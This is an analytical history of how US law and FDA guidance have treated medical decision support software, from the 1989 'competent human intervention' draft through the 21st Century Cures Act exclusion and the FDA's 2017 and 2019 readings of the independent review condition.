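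Accuracy figures and explanations help with different decisions. If a program is right in 90 percent of cases, that figure can help a hospital choose between products and help a physician decide how much weight to give the program in general. But she can't use it to identify which ten patients in a hundred have the wrong diagnosis. An explanation might help her do that, if it is faithful to what the program did and she can follow it. The human intervention test depends on catching errors in individual cases, so an accuracy figure cannot fully replace an explanation. The objectors were right, however, that some useful software could not supply an explanation. Many participants also wanted results stated as probabilities, but others suspected that clinicians were not sophisticated enough to understand them.

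Some speakers were more concerned about the people doing the checking. Paul Krieger, of a company that examined large numbers of Pap smears, warned that staff who read slides with computer assistance might become complacent and detect less than before. David Zahniser, of the device company Cytyc, pointed out that people pay closer attention when they know they are in a trial, so a study might overstate how well they would check a computer in ordinary work. He wanted trials to compare two groups under equal conditions, and he asked how the device might raise or lower vigilance in actual use. Stanley Lapidus, of Tufts University, argued that if a device was worse than a human at telling normal from abnormal, the label had to state this plainly, because people would otherwise assume that anything the FDA had approved must be better.

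Robert Schmidt, a radiologist at the University of Chicago, had the most encouraging results. Radiologists miss an estimated 30 percent of the breast cancers on mammograms. His group's program, which marks suspicious areas for the radiologist to consider, had identified 86 percent of the cancers found by screening among its first 1,149 patients. In retrospective studies, it had also marked about half of the lesions that radiologists had overlooked. This was a strong form of competent human intervention because the radiologist still read every image and made the final decision.

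But programs of this kind also produced one or two false marks per image. A screening examination usually has four images, and about five women in a thousand have cancer. For every thousand women, the radiologist would have to dismiss 4,000 to 8,000 false marks while staying alert to the few true ones. Some participants called false alarms a natural attribute of such systems that training and experience could deal with. They argued that software which only aids a diagnosis should not have to meet the standards for a device that makes one. The 1987 exemption rests on the same reasoning, which here depends on the radiologist remaining attentive after several thousand false marks.

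### Labels instead of approval

Six weeks earlier, John Sotos had proposed giving users evidence about a program without requiring the FDA to approve or reject it. His post to a mailing list on artificial intelligence in medicine, *FDA & medical software* (Sotos, 1995), responded to a recent meeting at the National Library of Medicine. Some people at the meeting feared that the FDA would stifle a young industry if it reviewed software the way it reviewed drugs. Others did not trust the market to sort good programs from bad, and Sotos noted that books claiming foot massage can cure diabetes were still on the market.

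Sotos proposed that every piece of medical software carry a label stating how thoroughly it had been evaluated. A rating of Zero would mean that nobody had formally evaluated the program, and the FDA would grant it to any product on request. To earn a One or higher, the manufacturer would run a study, before or after the product went on sale, and submit the results. An FDA panel would then set the rating based on the study's results and quality, including whether it was randomized and blinded. Sotos compared this to rating films instead of banning them. He made an exception for software that controls pacemakers and defibrillators, which would still have to meet the existing standard.

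The scheme would have been stricter than the 1987 draft in one respect for a program that lists diagnoses, because its maker would have had to submit it to the FDA even to get a rating of Zero. The agency could then have collected reports of harm, perhaps through a button in the software, and lowered the rating of a product that caused too much harm.

Sotos expected fear of lawsuits to be the main incentive for testing software. He imagined a lawyer asking a physician why she had used a program on a patient when it was labeled in large letters as never tested. She would have a defense if no better product existed. Otherwise, she would have a strong reason to choose a program with a higher rating, and manufacturers would have a reason to pay for studies.

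He acknowledged the difficulties, starting with the need for somebody to construct the rating scale. Programs that rated the design of a study already existed, but people at the meeting had cringed at the cost of randomized, blinded studies, which yield the best data, and recognized that other designs could be very informative. A single number might also leave out too much, for example if a program worked well for experienced users and badly for novices. Large companies could afford studies sooner than small ones. Updates were a particular problem, because it was unclear whether a program should keep its rating if a company spent millions of dollars earning a Three and then rewrote 40 percent of the program's rules for the next version.

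Sotos gave less thought to the label's limits. A hospital administrator may read it when buying the program, but the physician who uses the program two years later may not. Lapidus's worry about FDA approval applies equally to a Three, which might persuade the physician to check the program's recommendations less carefully. The label, which the FDA never adopted, would have improved the choice of software but done little to improve how physicians reviewed each recommendation.

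### The FDA tries again

The Council on Competitiveness, a policy group in Washington, published a report on health care technology in March 1996, which MD+DI described that July. The council found that physicians and organizations that had built decision support tools were not sharing them because they did not know where FDA regulation began. This fits the unfinished draft, under which a physician who supplied her own program to others might become a manufacturer. The council also objected that device rules required a new filing each time a maker changed a device, which would be unworkable for software that needs frequent adjustment. Rudolph told the magazine that having no policy was "doing more harm than good".

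The FDA planned to produce a policy with the industry's help. In June 1996, Halasey expected the policy to sort software into three tiers, with the heaviest requirements for programs that posed the greatest risk to patients or users, and to cover standalone software for planning and processing. Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA to hold medical software hearing* (1996) announced a workshop for September 3 and 4, which the agency organized with the National Library of Medicine to clear up confusion about its requirements. Rudolph thought a policy might follow fairly quickly.

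Opposition came faster. Hospitals were building electronic patient records when their managers learned that the FDA might treat the software as a device. Linda Kloss, who led the American Health Information Management Association, called the prospect "a terrible barrier" in *FDA considers a move to regulate hospital patient information software* (1997). Randolph Miller, a professor of biomedical informatics at Vanderbilt University, found the FDA's motives hard to understand. He and his colleagues knew of no significant incidents in which medical software had hurt patients, while there was plenty of documentation of computers preventing harm.

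The first half of Miller's statement was wrong if taken literally, since the Therac-25 had killed three people about a decade earlier. He presumably meant software that was not part of a machine, but he still overlooked blood banks. *FDA weighs policing electronic patient record* (1997) reported that blood banks had accidentally released tainted blood in the 1980s, partly because of errors in their software. The industry saw the episode as a case against regulation. In the same article, Ed Larsen, a consultant to the Center for Healthcare Information Management, which represented software suppliers, said that the FDA's response had "basically stopped the industry in its tracks" and that more than half of the companies making blood bank software had gone out of business. He did not estimate how many errors the rules had prevented, or how many of the failed companies had been selling bad software.

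By May 1997, the FDA's senior staff were considering a draft proposal that Rudolph had written. Rudolph said the agency would like to give hospitals that wrote their own programs the exemption that individual practitioners already had, but it had not decided. He hoped to announce something "within the next few months".

### The consortium's plan of 1997

Late in 1997, before the announcement, Miller and Reed Gardner published a plan on behalf of a consortium of professional organizations, *Recommendations for Responsible Monitoring and Regulation of Clinical Software Systems* (Miller and Gardner, 1997). Medical librarians, informatics specialists and Larsen's client, the suppliers' center, supported it. The American College of Physicians and the American Nurses Association were also among the bodies that helped write or endorsed the plan, so it had some backing from the doctors and nurses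 who would have to intervene.

The plan divided clinical software into four risk categories, each with a corresponding class of monitoring and regulation. Most software would be exempt from FDA regulation. The agency would concentrate on systems that posed the highest clinical risk and left limited opportunity for competent human intervention. Miller and Gardner argued that the FDA needed this focus because budgets and other constraints limited the number and type of systems it could regulate effectively. Hospitals and other users would use local committees to oversee the software they ran, and developers would adopt a code of good business practices.

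The consortium kept the 1987 test but also considered the severity of possible harm. An automatic insulin pump is dangerous and nobody checks the dose, so it warrants FDA regulation on both counts. A program for searching medical journals is at the opposite extreme. A program that recommends chemotherapy doses falls between them, since a mistake could kill but an oncologist and a pharmacist both have time to check the dose first. Under the plan's general principle, their review would count in favor of lighter regulation.

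The plan treated risk as depending on the setting as well as the product, which was the best argument for local oversight. The same dosing program is safer in a hospital where a pharmacist recalculates every order than in one where a nurse confirms it alone at night. The FDA reviews a product once for the whole country without knowing how each hospital uses it, while a local committee knows its own hospital's arrangements. The committee can also find out what staff have altered since the software arrived, a problem Basile had raised in 1988. The committees would be somewhat like the boards that already reviewed research on human subjects in American hospitals, with local members making decisions under federal rules.

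Local oversight had serious weaknesses, though. Kloss, whose association backed the plan, had conceded earlier that year that there were no standards for judging which software was fit to use. "Do we just rely on what the vendors tell us?" she asked. A committee would often have had little information besides the vendors' claims. When someone at the 1996 workshop suggested that outside professionals should be able to examine a diagnostic program's algorithm and representative data, as in scientific peer review, the commercial participants were unenthusiastic because of their trade secrets. Companies reluctant to show their software to the FDA, which has legal duties of confidentiality, were unlikely to show it to every hospital that bought a copy.

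Hospitals were not always neutral judges either. Hundreds of them had written software for their own use, and the FDA thought these programs might need oversight to protect patients. A committee reviewing such a program would judge the work of colleagues, on behalf of the institution that had paid for it. A physician in a small private practice might have no committee.

Even a well-informed and independent committee would see too few cases to find rare errors. Suppose a program gives a dangerous answer for one patient in a thousand. A hospital that tests it on 100 patients has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no dangerous answer (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905). If 30 hospitals each run the same test and pool their results, the chance that all of them miss the error falls to about 5 percent. A national body can pool results, but separate committees can do so only if somebody makes them report to one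 another. Laurie Mango, of a company that made a Pap smear device, argued similarly at the 1996 workshop that because American laboratories examined more than 50 million smears a year, an abnormality too rare for one laboratory to notice could still affect tens of thousands of women.

The Therac-25 accidents had already shown that hospitals can miss a fault when each investigates alone. Staff in Yakima suspected their machine and then cleared it, partly because of the manufacturer's assurances.

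The FDA's own record weakens these objections somewhat. The agency had cleared the Therac-25 without finding the error, and no reviewer can test for every condition. Local committees could also have worked alongside a national system for reporting errors, which would have addressed the problem of small numbers. But the consortium wanted most clinical software free of FDA regulation, and a voluntary code does little to make a company tell one hospital about a failure at another.

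### The withdrawal of the draft

The FDA never issued the general policy that Rudolph had promised. It abandoned its 1989 draft policy in the *Annual Comprehensive List of Guidance Documents at the Food and Drug Administration*, published in the Federal Register on January 5, 2005. The list covered guidance in use, drafts out for comment, and documents the agency had withdrawn since the previous comprehensive list in October 2001. The 1989 draft appeared in it twice, once as current and once as withdrawn.

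A software company that looked up the draft in January could therefore have concluded that it still applied. Five weeks later, on February 11, the agency published a correction to the *Annual Comprehensive List* (2005). It removed the draft from the current documents, said it had listed the draft "in error as both current and withdrawn", and confirmed the withdrawal. The agency had made the same mistake with a memorandum on reviewing computer-controlled devices. The exact date of the draft's withdrawal remains unclear because the January list mixed documents the FDA was withdrawing that day with others it had withdrawn earlier.

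The FDA gave its reasons six years later, in the 2011 rule on medical device data systems. The agency wrote that the use of software as a medical device had grown exponentially since 1989, and that computer systems had become so complex and diverse that a single policy for all of them would be impractical. Buenafe and Bierman (2011) wrote more bluntly that technology had bypassed the draft. The FDA's reasoning was close to the argument Schneider had made in 1996 with his 36 combinations. It explains why the FDA gave up on one policy for all software, but not why it did not write the narrower one Rudolph had been working on, for programs that advise clinicians.

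In place of the draft, the agency offered the principle that regulation should depend primarily on the risk to the patient if a device fails to perform according to its specifications. This suits a system that stores or transmits data, where failure means losing or garbling them, better than it suits an expert system. If a specialist writes a mistaken rule about antibiotics and the program applies it as written, the program has met its specifications but the advice is still wrong. A physician who checked the advice could catch either that error or a malfunction, so in this respect the human intervention test covered more than the principle that followed it.

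The withdrawal removed the only general statement that makers of advisory programs did not have to register or file. It did not exempt any software from the law. As Arnold & Porter's *FDA's Final Rule on Medical Device Data Systems Signals Active Regulation* (2011) noted, the FDA still held that information technology could fall under its authority.

Developers had other documents to work from, but these dealt mainly with how to build and document software. In December 1996, the FDA announced a draft of its *Guidance for the Content of Premarket Submissions for Medical Devices Containing Software* (1996), and it issued a later version in May 1998 (FDA 1998). FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation; Draft Guidance; Availability* (1997) introduced advice on how to show that software does what its maker intends. In May 2005, four months after the withdrawal, the agency published new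 guidance on premarket filings, which combined two earlier documents. It listed the documentation the FDA recommended for software devices, "including stand-alone software applications", and stayed in use until FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) replaced it.

All of this helped a company that already knew it had to file. A company whose program listed diagnoses could learn from the 2005 guidance how to document its software for the FDA. But to find out whether it needed the agency's permission to sell the program, it had to interpret the 1976 definition of a device itself or ask the FDA.

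## From withdrawn draft to statute, 2005 to 2016

After 2005, the FDA dealt with software one kind of product at a time. In its 2019 policy on mobile apps, the FDA acknowledged that it had not issued an overarching software policy and had instead formally classified certain types of software as devices. A 2011 classification rule, for example, covered medical device data systems, which transfer, store, convert or display data from other devices without interpreting it. Such a system might copy readings from a blood pressure monitor into a patient's record for a physician to read the next day.

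These systems had fallen into class III by default, so in theory each one needed premarket approval. The FDA moved them to class I and exempted them from premarket notification, but their makers still had to register, follow the rules on manufacturing practice and report injuries. Harvey Rudolph had said in 1996 that the agency would have to write this sort of regulation before any exemption took effect, but it never wrote one for advisory programs in general. Companies now knew their duties for software that stored a patient's potassium level, but not for software that recommended a treatment for low potassium.

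### Mobile apps and the postponed question

Smartphones brought many new companies into medical software. The FDA published draft guidance on mobile medical apps in July 2011, but the industry was still waiting for the final version in March 2013. That month, Thompson told a House subcommittee that thousands of health apps were already on sale (*Testimony of Bradley Merrill Thompson*, 2013). He represented a coalition of device makers, app developers and others, and he wanted the FDA to enforce its rules as well as clarify them. He described an app that read urine test strips through a phone's camera. The company promoted the app on its website for managing diabetes but stated in a disclaimer at the bottom of the home page that it was not a medical device. The FDA had regulated urinalysis instruments for 26 years, and Thompson asked how firms that paid to follow the rules could compete with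 one that ignored them.

The final guidance appeared in September 2013. Jeffrey Shuren, head of the FDA's device center, explained it at a House hearing that November (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Examining Federal Regulation of Mobile Medical Apps and Other Health Software*, 2014). The agency would regulate apps that turned a phone into a kind of device it already regulated, such as an electrocardiograph, or that served as an accessory to one, such as a remote control for a CT scanner. It would use enforcement discretion for all other apps that met the definition of a device. It also stopped enforcing the rules for some functions it had been regulating, including medication reminders and drug interaction checks.

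The guidance did not settle how to treat clinical decision support (CDS) software, which gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care. Shuren said stakeholders had asked the FDA to address CDS separately, in a report the agency was preparing with two others. The subject came up anyway when Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky asked about apps that calculate doses of Coumadin, a blood thinner that can cause fatal bleeding. Shuren replied that the agency was stepping back from much dosing software, but not from programs that plan radiation treatment. Those calculations could take a physicist and an oncologist weeks, and nobody could quickly redo them "with paper and pencil". His distinction depended on whether the user could check the answer, much like the competent human intervention test the FDA had withdrawn eight years earlier.

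The FDA Safety and Innovation Act of 2012 required the FDA, the Federal Communications Commission and the office that coordinates federal policy on electronic health records to propose a risk-based framework for health software by January 2014. The three agencies published a draft report in April 2014. It sorted software by function into three groups: administrative functions such as billing, "health management" functions, and medical device functions such as detecting tumors on scans. It put most decision support in the health management group, and the FDA did not intend to focus its oversight on that group even where a product met the legal definition of a device. The FDA still had to clarify which decision support it would regulate.

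### The SOFTWARE and PROTECT bills

By then some members of Congress were trying to settle the matter by statute. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had introduced the SOFTWARE Act on October 22, 2013, less than a month after the final app guidance. ProPublica's *H.R.3303* (2013) lists 38 cosponsors, 14 of them Democrats.

Supporters objected that the FDA could withdraw its enforcement discretion. At the November hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Joseph Pitts, warned that nothing guaranteed that Shuren's successor "won't go back on this guidance tomorrow". Shuren conceded that the guidance could change, but only after a public process, which he said could be slow. For example, the FDA had been trying for 15 years to change its enforcement policy on tests that laboratories develop themselves. Developers also had a financial reason to want their products out of the device category,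 because Congress had put a 2.3 percent excise tax on medical devices. Thompson had testified in March that the FDA could do only so much to narrow the tax's reach.

The bill divided software into three categories. "Medical software" would stay under the FDA. According to CCHP's *HR 3303* (2021), it included software marketed to change the body directly, and some software that recommended treatment to consumers without a health care provider involved. AuntMinnie's *House subcommittee mulls new approach to mobile app regulation* describes "clinical software" as software that could analyze patients' data but did not directly change the body, and that its makers marketed only to providers. "Health software" covered products such as platforms and data storage. The last two categories would leave the FDA's jurisdiction and come under a new framework, to be designed later.

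Aetna, IBM, Verizon and an alliance of app developers sent letters of support. *SOFTWARE Act Will Enhance Patient Safety and Medical Innovation* (2013), a statement from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argued that clearer rules would speed up innovation and let regulators concentrate on the riskiest products. Mike Marchlik of McKesson, which sold software to hospitals, told the hearing that the FDA's rules suited physical products with long development cycles, whereas his industry released improvements within days. He also argued that the FDA had little expertise in clinical software and did not regulate medical and nursing practice, where people customized and used the software.

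Shuren called legislation premature and listed products that the bill would remove from FDA oversight, including programs that mark possible cancers on mammograms, programs that choose which parts of a Pap smear a person should examine, and software for planning radiation treatment. Trained people use all three, but Shuren still wanted the FDA to check their accuracy. If the Pap smear program chose the wrong parts of the slide, he said, the person examining them might miss a cancer. Henry Waxman, the senior Democrat on the full committee, doubted that Congress needed to act at all, since a statute is much harder to correct than guidance. An industry attorney quoted in IPI's *Bipartisan House Bill Attempts to Limit FDA's HIT Oversight* objected that the bill would exempt software before anyone had outlined the framework meant to replace the FDA's.

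Senators Deb Fischer, Angus King and Marco Rubio introduced a similar bill, the PROTECT Act, in February 2014. Fischer told the Senate that she wanted to protect innovation from overregulation and excessive taxation (Congressional Record, 2014). The Patient, Consumer, and Public Health Coalition replied in its *Letter of Opposition for the Preventing Regulatory Overreach To Enhance Care Technology* that the bill would exempt clinical software from FDA oversight while Congress was still waiting for the study it had ordered.

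Opposition also came from within the industry. Thompson called the bill a "meat cleaver" in remarks that Epstein Becker Green posted as *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Debate Over FDA Oversight of Apps Continues* (2014). He thought freeing decision support apps from regulation regardless of risk was "a colossally bad idea", for the industry as well as for patients. When the three-agency report came out in April, Fischer and King complained that it assumed "continued and undefined authority" over low-risk software, in a statement from the Office of Sen. Deb Fischer, *Fischer, King React to Administration's Draft Health IT Report*. Their bill died in committee, as LegiScan's *US SB2007* (2014) records.

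### How the decision support wording changed

The 2013 definition of clinical software depended on who the customer was and whether the software acted directly on the body. It did not require the software to explain anything, so a program that told an oncologist to double a chemotherapy dose and gave no reason could have qualified.

A revised draft of the SOFTWARE Act instead defined medical software to include programs that analyze a patient's information to recommend "a single treatment" or course of treatment to a professional, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Proposed SOFTWARE Act Amends Software Regulations*. The drafters presumably thought that a physician has to exercise judgment to choose among three options but may simply accept a single one. A software maker could get around such a rule by adding two options that no physician would choose.

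In January 2015, the House committee included SOFTWARE Act language in a discussion draft of the 21st Century Cures bill, a large package on medical research and regulation. The Pink Sheet, a trade publication, found that this language differed significantly from the 2013 bill. Blackburn introduced another version that spring. Chemical Facility Security News (2015) summarized it as defining "health software" by exclusion, roughly as medical software with no direct effect on a patient's health or safety.

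The wording that became law came through the Senate. Michael Bennet, a Democrat, and Orrin Hatch, a Republican, introduced the MEDTECH Act on April 27, 2015, and the Senate's health committee rewrote it a year later. The U.S. Senate's *Medical Electronic Data Technology Enhancement for Consumers' Health Act* (2015) prints both versions, with the old text struck out. The first version already included the idea of independent review, excluding software that "enables" a professional to review the basis for each recommendation, such that the maker did not intend the professional to "rely solely" on it.

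The committee changed "rely solely" to "rely primarily", which made the exclusion harder to obtain. Suppose a program recommends an antibiotic, and its maker expects physicians to follow the recommendation after glancing at the patient's allergies. The physicians would be relying primarily but not solely on the program, because they also look at the allergies.

The committee also replaced "enables" with "for the purpose of enabling", which helped makers because the condition now concerned what they intended the software to do, whether or not it succeeded. A program whose explanation most physicians misunderstand would fail the first wording but might pass the second.

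The committee also gave the government the power to bring dangerous software back under device rules, a power missing from the 2015 version. The original bill had a different safeguard, requiring the Secretary of Health and Human Services, whose department includes the FDA, to ensure that the excluded decision support and records software met appropriate quality standards for development and validation. Section 3060 of the Cures Act, as enacted, omits this safeguard and instead requires a public report every two years on the risks and benefits of the excluded software.

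The decision support clause that Congress enacted in December 2016 matches the committee's 2016 wording almost exactly. Software industry lobbyists were "delighted", according to Citeline's *'Cures' Bill Circumvents FDA On Medical Software Regs*. The House voted 392 to 26 for the Act and the Senate 94 to 5 (Sarata, 2016, *The 21st Century Cures Act (Division A of P.L. 114-255)*). These margins are weak evidence of support for the software provision, since the same Act authorized money for cancer research and for fighting opioid addiction.

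### Section 520(o)(1)(E), clause by clause

Section 3060 added subsection 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, removing five kinds of software function from the definition of a device. The first four are providing administrative support, encouraging a healthy lifestyle, serving as electronic patient records, and transferring, storing or displaying test results and device data. *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software after 21st Century Cures* (Evans and Ossorio, 2018) points out that the FDA had already said it did not intend to regulate several of these, so for them the Act mainly made the FDA's existing choice mandatory. The fifth, in paragraph (1)(E), is decision support, where the law had been less settled.

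Paragraph (1)(E), which the U.S. Congress enacted in *114th Congress Public Law 255*, opens with an exception. A function stays under device law if its maker intends it to acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device (a product that tests samples such as blood), or "a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system". The mammogram programs that Shuren wanted to keep are therefore still devices, even if a radiologist reads every image and the software explains every mark. Software that interprets electrocardiogram signals also appears to fall under the exception.

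A function outside that exception must meet three more conditions to escape the definition of a device.

Under clause (i), the maker must intend the software to show, print or analyze a patient's medical information, or general medical knowledge such as published studies and practice guidelines. The clause is broader than the old idea of library functions because it includes analysis as well as retrieval.

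Under clause (ii), the software must support or provide recommendations to "a health care professional" about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. If a company sells the same program to patients, the statutory paragraph does not exclude it. The clause does not require the professional to know the relevant field, although the word "competent" in the drafts had at least left open the possibility of such a requirement.

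Clause (iii) contains the condition that the FDA now calls Criterion 4. The software must be meant to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the maker does not intend her to rely primarily on any of them when deciding about an individual patient. Evans and Ossorio interpret this as requiring the software to explain its rationale in terms that a clinician could understand, question and possibly reject.

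The condition is easiest to meet when software applies existing knowledge. If a program warns that a new antibiotic will strengthen the effect of a patient's blood thinner, it can show the physician the patient's list of medicines and the relevant passage of the drug's label. Evans and Ossorio contrast this with software that draws its own conclusions from data, such as a program that mines the records of a hospital's intensive care patients to predict whether admitting a particular patient would help her. No guideline or label contains that prediction. The program could list the factors that counted most, but the physician would have no independent way to tell whether it had weighted them correctly.

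They also question an assumption they see behind the clause, that a physician's override always makes patients safer. A physician may have information about the patient that the program lacks, but she may also reject good advice, and they note that physicians widely disregard warnings on drug labels.

It is hard to show that a manufacturer fails clause (iii), because the clause depends on what the manufacturer intended, not on whether the software succeeds in explaining itself. Evans and Ossorio report that in practice a manufacturer's own statements tend to determine the finding of intent, and that the FDA has had little success inferring intent from a known misuse of a product. Physicians' behavior would also be ambiguous evidence. If a physician accepts 98 of a program's 100 recommendations, she may be relying on it without thinking, or she may have checked all 100 and found two mistakes.

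### Exceptions and the power to bring software back

The rest of the subsection limits what a maker gains when a product combines several functions, as many do. If an infusion pump also displays treatment guidelines, the FDA cannot regulate the guideline display as a device, but when it reviews the pump, it may assess how the display affects the pump's safety.

The Secretary can also return a decision support function to device regulation after finding that its use "would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". The Secretary must publish the finding and the evidence with a proposed order, allow at least 30 days for comment, and then issue a final order. The same power covers patient records and data transfer, but not administrative or lifestyle software. Thompson's article on an industry coalition's guidelines, *Coalition Finalizes Guidelines for the Design of Medium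 Risk Clinical Decision Support*, called this power a way for the FDA to "clawback" software.

The Secretary has to consider four matters:

- how likely and how severe the harm would be if the function did not perform as intended
- how far its maker intends it to support a professional's clinical judgment
- whether a professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the information or recommendation
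- who will use it, and in what setting

The first of these, like the principle that replaced the 1989 draft, applies better to malfunctions than to bad advice. The finding also requires evidence, which may be hard to collect because a company whose software is not a device has no duty under device law to report injuries to the FDA.

Two further provisions preserve the FDA's existing authority. One covers software used in making and transfusing blood products, where faulty programs had contributed to the release of tainted blood in the 1980s. The other preserves the FDA's power to regulate software that meets the criteria for class III, the class for the riskiest devices. How this second provision relates to the exclusion is unclear. The class III criteria include products of substantial importance in preventing harm to health, which could include much of the software that advises on serious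 illness, and the provision does not mention the notice and comment that the Secretary needs to issue an order. *The 21st Century Cures Medical Software Provisions*, an analysis by the law firm Akin Gump, warned clients that the FDA kept "several avenues" for applying device requirements to exempted functions.

### The statute and the 1989 draft

| | 1989 draft policy | Section 520(o)(1)(E) |
|---|---|---|
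| Who reviews | A competent person | A health care professional |
| What must be reviewable | The software's output | The basis for its recommendations |
| When | Before the output affects a patient | No time stated, but the review must serve a diagnosis or treatment decision |
| Inputs excluded | None | Medical images, signals from in vitro diagnostic devices, and patterns or signals from signal acquisition systems |
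| Legal effect | Still a device, but the maker would not have to register, list or file a premarket notification | Not a device |

The draft required that the professional have a chance to intervene, while the statute requires that the software be intended to let the professional review the basis for its advice. A bare list of likely diagnoses, which passed the draft's test, would probably not meet clause (iii). The statute in effect resolves the question that FDA officials raised about such lists in 1988.

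The statute is less explicit than the draft about time, and paragraph (1)(E) does not mention urgency. But an explanation is of little use to a physician who has ten seconds to read it, so a maker of software for such emergencies would find it hard to argue that it did not intend physicians to rely primarily on the recommendation.

The legal effect changed even more. Under the draft, the maker of an exempt program kept the other duties of a device maker, and the FDA could have ended the exemption by revising its policy. The maker of a program that meets the Cures Act's conditions has none of those duties, and the FDA can't impose them through a policy change alone. It has to follow the procedure for issuing an order, rely on one of the preserved powers, or ask Congress to amend the law. The Act also gave makers a right they could defend in court, whereas the draft had never become final.

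In 1986, Vincent Brannigan argued before Congress that programs that only evaluate patients' data were not devices under existing law. In 2016, Congress excluded some of these programs from the definition of a device, but only if they met conditions he had not proposed.

### Whether Congress drew on the old drafts

The drafts and the statute both exempt software that a knowledgeable person can check, so the statute may descend from the drafts. The clearest evidence of a link is Marchlik's testimony for McKesson in 2013. He told the subcommittee that what the bill called medical software affects the patient directly, "without the ability of a clinician to intervene", while clinical software informs the clinician's treatment. He added that the bill's three categories were consistent with "historic FDA software guidance". Marchlik had also worked with more than 100 hospital, physician and patient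 organizations on recommendations for regulating health software, under the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank.

A trade press article excerpted in Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Article, "Bipartisan House Bill Attempts to Limit* used similar language, reporting that the bill would leave the FDA overseeing apps that change a patient's physiology "with little opportunity for human intervention". People discussing the SOFTWARE Act were therefore using terms from the 1980s.

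But Marchlik supported the bill and was testifying about its merits, and in his oral statement he did not name the 1987 or 1989 draft or say that anyone had worked from them. The categories he defended also disappeared before 2016. The enacted clause came from the MEDTECH Act, and neither that bill's decision support wording nor the clause itself mentions the drafts or uses the phrase "competent human intervention".

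At the same hearing, Donna Christensen, the delegate from the Virgin Islands, asked Shuren about the history of the FDA's oversight of software, which gave him an obvious chance to bring up the old policy. He explained why the definition of a device was broad enough to cover software, described an app for monitoring fetuses, and talked about the handheld diagnostic scanner in *Star Trek*, but he did not mention the drafts.

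The idea of reliance may have come from a different source. Epstein Becker Green's *Regulatory Framework for Clinical Decision Support Software* recommended that regulators consider a "substantial dependence" standard for deciding which decision support software to regulate. That standard is closer to "rely primarily" than anything in the 1989 test, although the resemblance doesn't prove borrowing here either. The statute's wording is closest to the drafts in the provision for bringing software back under regulation, which requires the Secretary to consider whether a professional has "a reasonable opportunity" to review the basis of a recommendation. The statute's drafters could easily have arrived at that phrase independently, since anyone who wants to exempt advice that a physician can check has to ask whether she will have the chance to check it.

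The claim that the Cures Act derives from the old drafts is therefore an inference, based on their resemblance and on Marchlik's remark about an earlier bill.

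## How the FDA has read the independent review condition since 2017

The Cures Act does not specify what a clinician needs in order to review the basis for a program's advice. The FDA has addressed this four times, in drafts of December 2017 and September 2019, a final guidance of September 2022, and a revision of January 2026. None of these documents has the force of law, but companies have little else to rely on when deciding whether to file with the agency.

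One example helps compare the FDA's readings of the condition. Suppose a company sells hospitals a program that recommends antibiotics. A patient has a urinary infection that can wait a few hours for treatment, and the laboratory has identified the bacterium and the drugs that kill it. The program reads the laboratory report, takes the patient's allergies and kidney function from her record, applies a published treatment guideline and recommends one antibiotic. It also shows the physician the guideline passage and patient facts that led to the choice.

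### The 2017 draft: reaching the same recommendation alone

In its first draft, *Clinical and Patient Decision Support Software* (2017), the FDA wanted software to clearly explain its purpose, its intended user, and the inputs and rationale behind a recommendation. The FDA also added a test that is not in the statute: users had to be able to reach the software's answer on their own, with the software only as secondary support. The sources also had to be public, easy to find and understandable to the user.

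The antibiotic program passes this test because a physician with the laboratory report and the guideline can work out the answer herself. The FDA's examples of products that were not devices included software that compares a patient's results with practice guidelines to recommend therapy. They also included software that made a single, precise recommendation to raise the oxygen supplied by a ventilator by a set amount when an adult patient's blood oxygen fell within a certain range.

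A physician who can do a program's work herself has a good chance of recognizing a wrong answer. But almost no software that learns from data could qualify for the exemption under a test that required this ability. The FDA wrote that nobody could independently evaluate a recommendation based on non-public information. Evans and Ossorio read the statute less strictly, as requiring only a rationale that a clinician could question. A physician may well find the flaw in a statistical argument that she could not have constructed herself.

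The draft also required only that the user be able to reproduce the result, however long it took. A patient who takes 12 medicines has 66 pairs that could interact. A physician could look up every pair and arrive at the same warnings as a program that checks for interactions, so the FDA treated such programs as non-devices. But hospitals buy these programs because physicians do not have time to look up all the pairs.

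Software that advises patients remained a device under the Cures Act, but the FDA proposed not to enforce the rules for such software if it met parallel conditions, including an explanation the patient could follow. The agency would still regulate a program that gave patients instructions for changing their dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a home blood test.

### The 2019 draft: explanations and risk categories

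The second draft, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2019), dropped the sentence about reaching the same recommendation. Instead, developers were to describe in plain language the data they had used to develop an algorithm and the logic it used to produce a recommendation. Sources no longer had to be public and could include information the developer gave directly to the user. Lenz (2019), in *FDA Issues a Second Draft Guidance for Clinical Decision Support Software*, took the question to be whether a provider could independently confirm the output from the same inputs and basis.

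Under this reading, machine learning software could meet the condition. One of the FDA's examples was an algorithm that helps physicians tell influenza from other illnesses using current patient records. The FDA considered the software a device unless the developer explained its logic and inputs.

Commenters disagreed about how much explanation to require. Akin Gump's *New Draft Policy on Clinical Decision Support Software* pointed out that the demand for "available" sources suited tools built on published literature, but more advanced tools also draw on specialized case studies and patient data that users cannot readily obtain. The National Center for Health Research, in its posted comments, wanted the FDA to ask for more, including a description of the data models and "informatics pipelines" behind any program that used artificial intelligence. Such a description could help a hospital's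 technical staff choose a product, but it would be little help to a physician deciding whether the program is wrong about a particular patient.

The FDA also considered what software leaves out. It classed programs that interpret genetic variants as devices partly because users could not see what information the programs had excluded, and so could not judge whether excluding it was right. The antibiotic program would have the same defect if it showed the passage that supports its choice but omitted a footnote about pregnant patients, because the basis would look complete to the physician.

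The draft also introduced risk categories from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators that includes the FDA. The forum's 2014 framework rates software by how much its information matters to a decision and how serious the patient's condition is. Software may "inform" clinical management, "drive" it, or treat or diagnose, and the condition may be non-serious, serious or critical.

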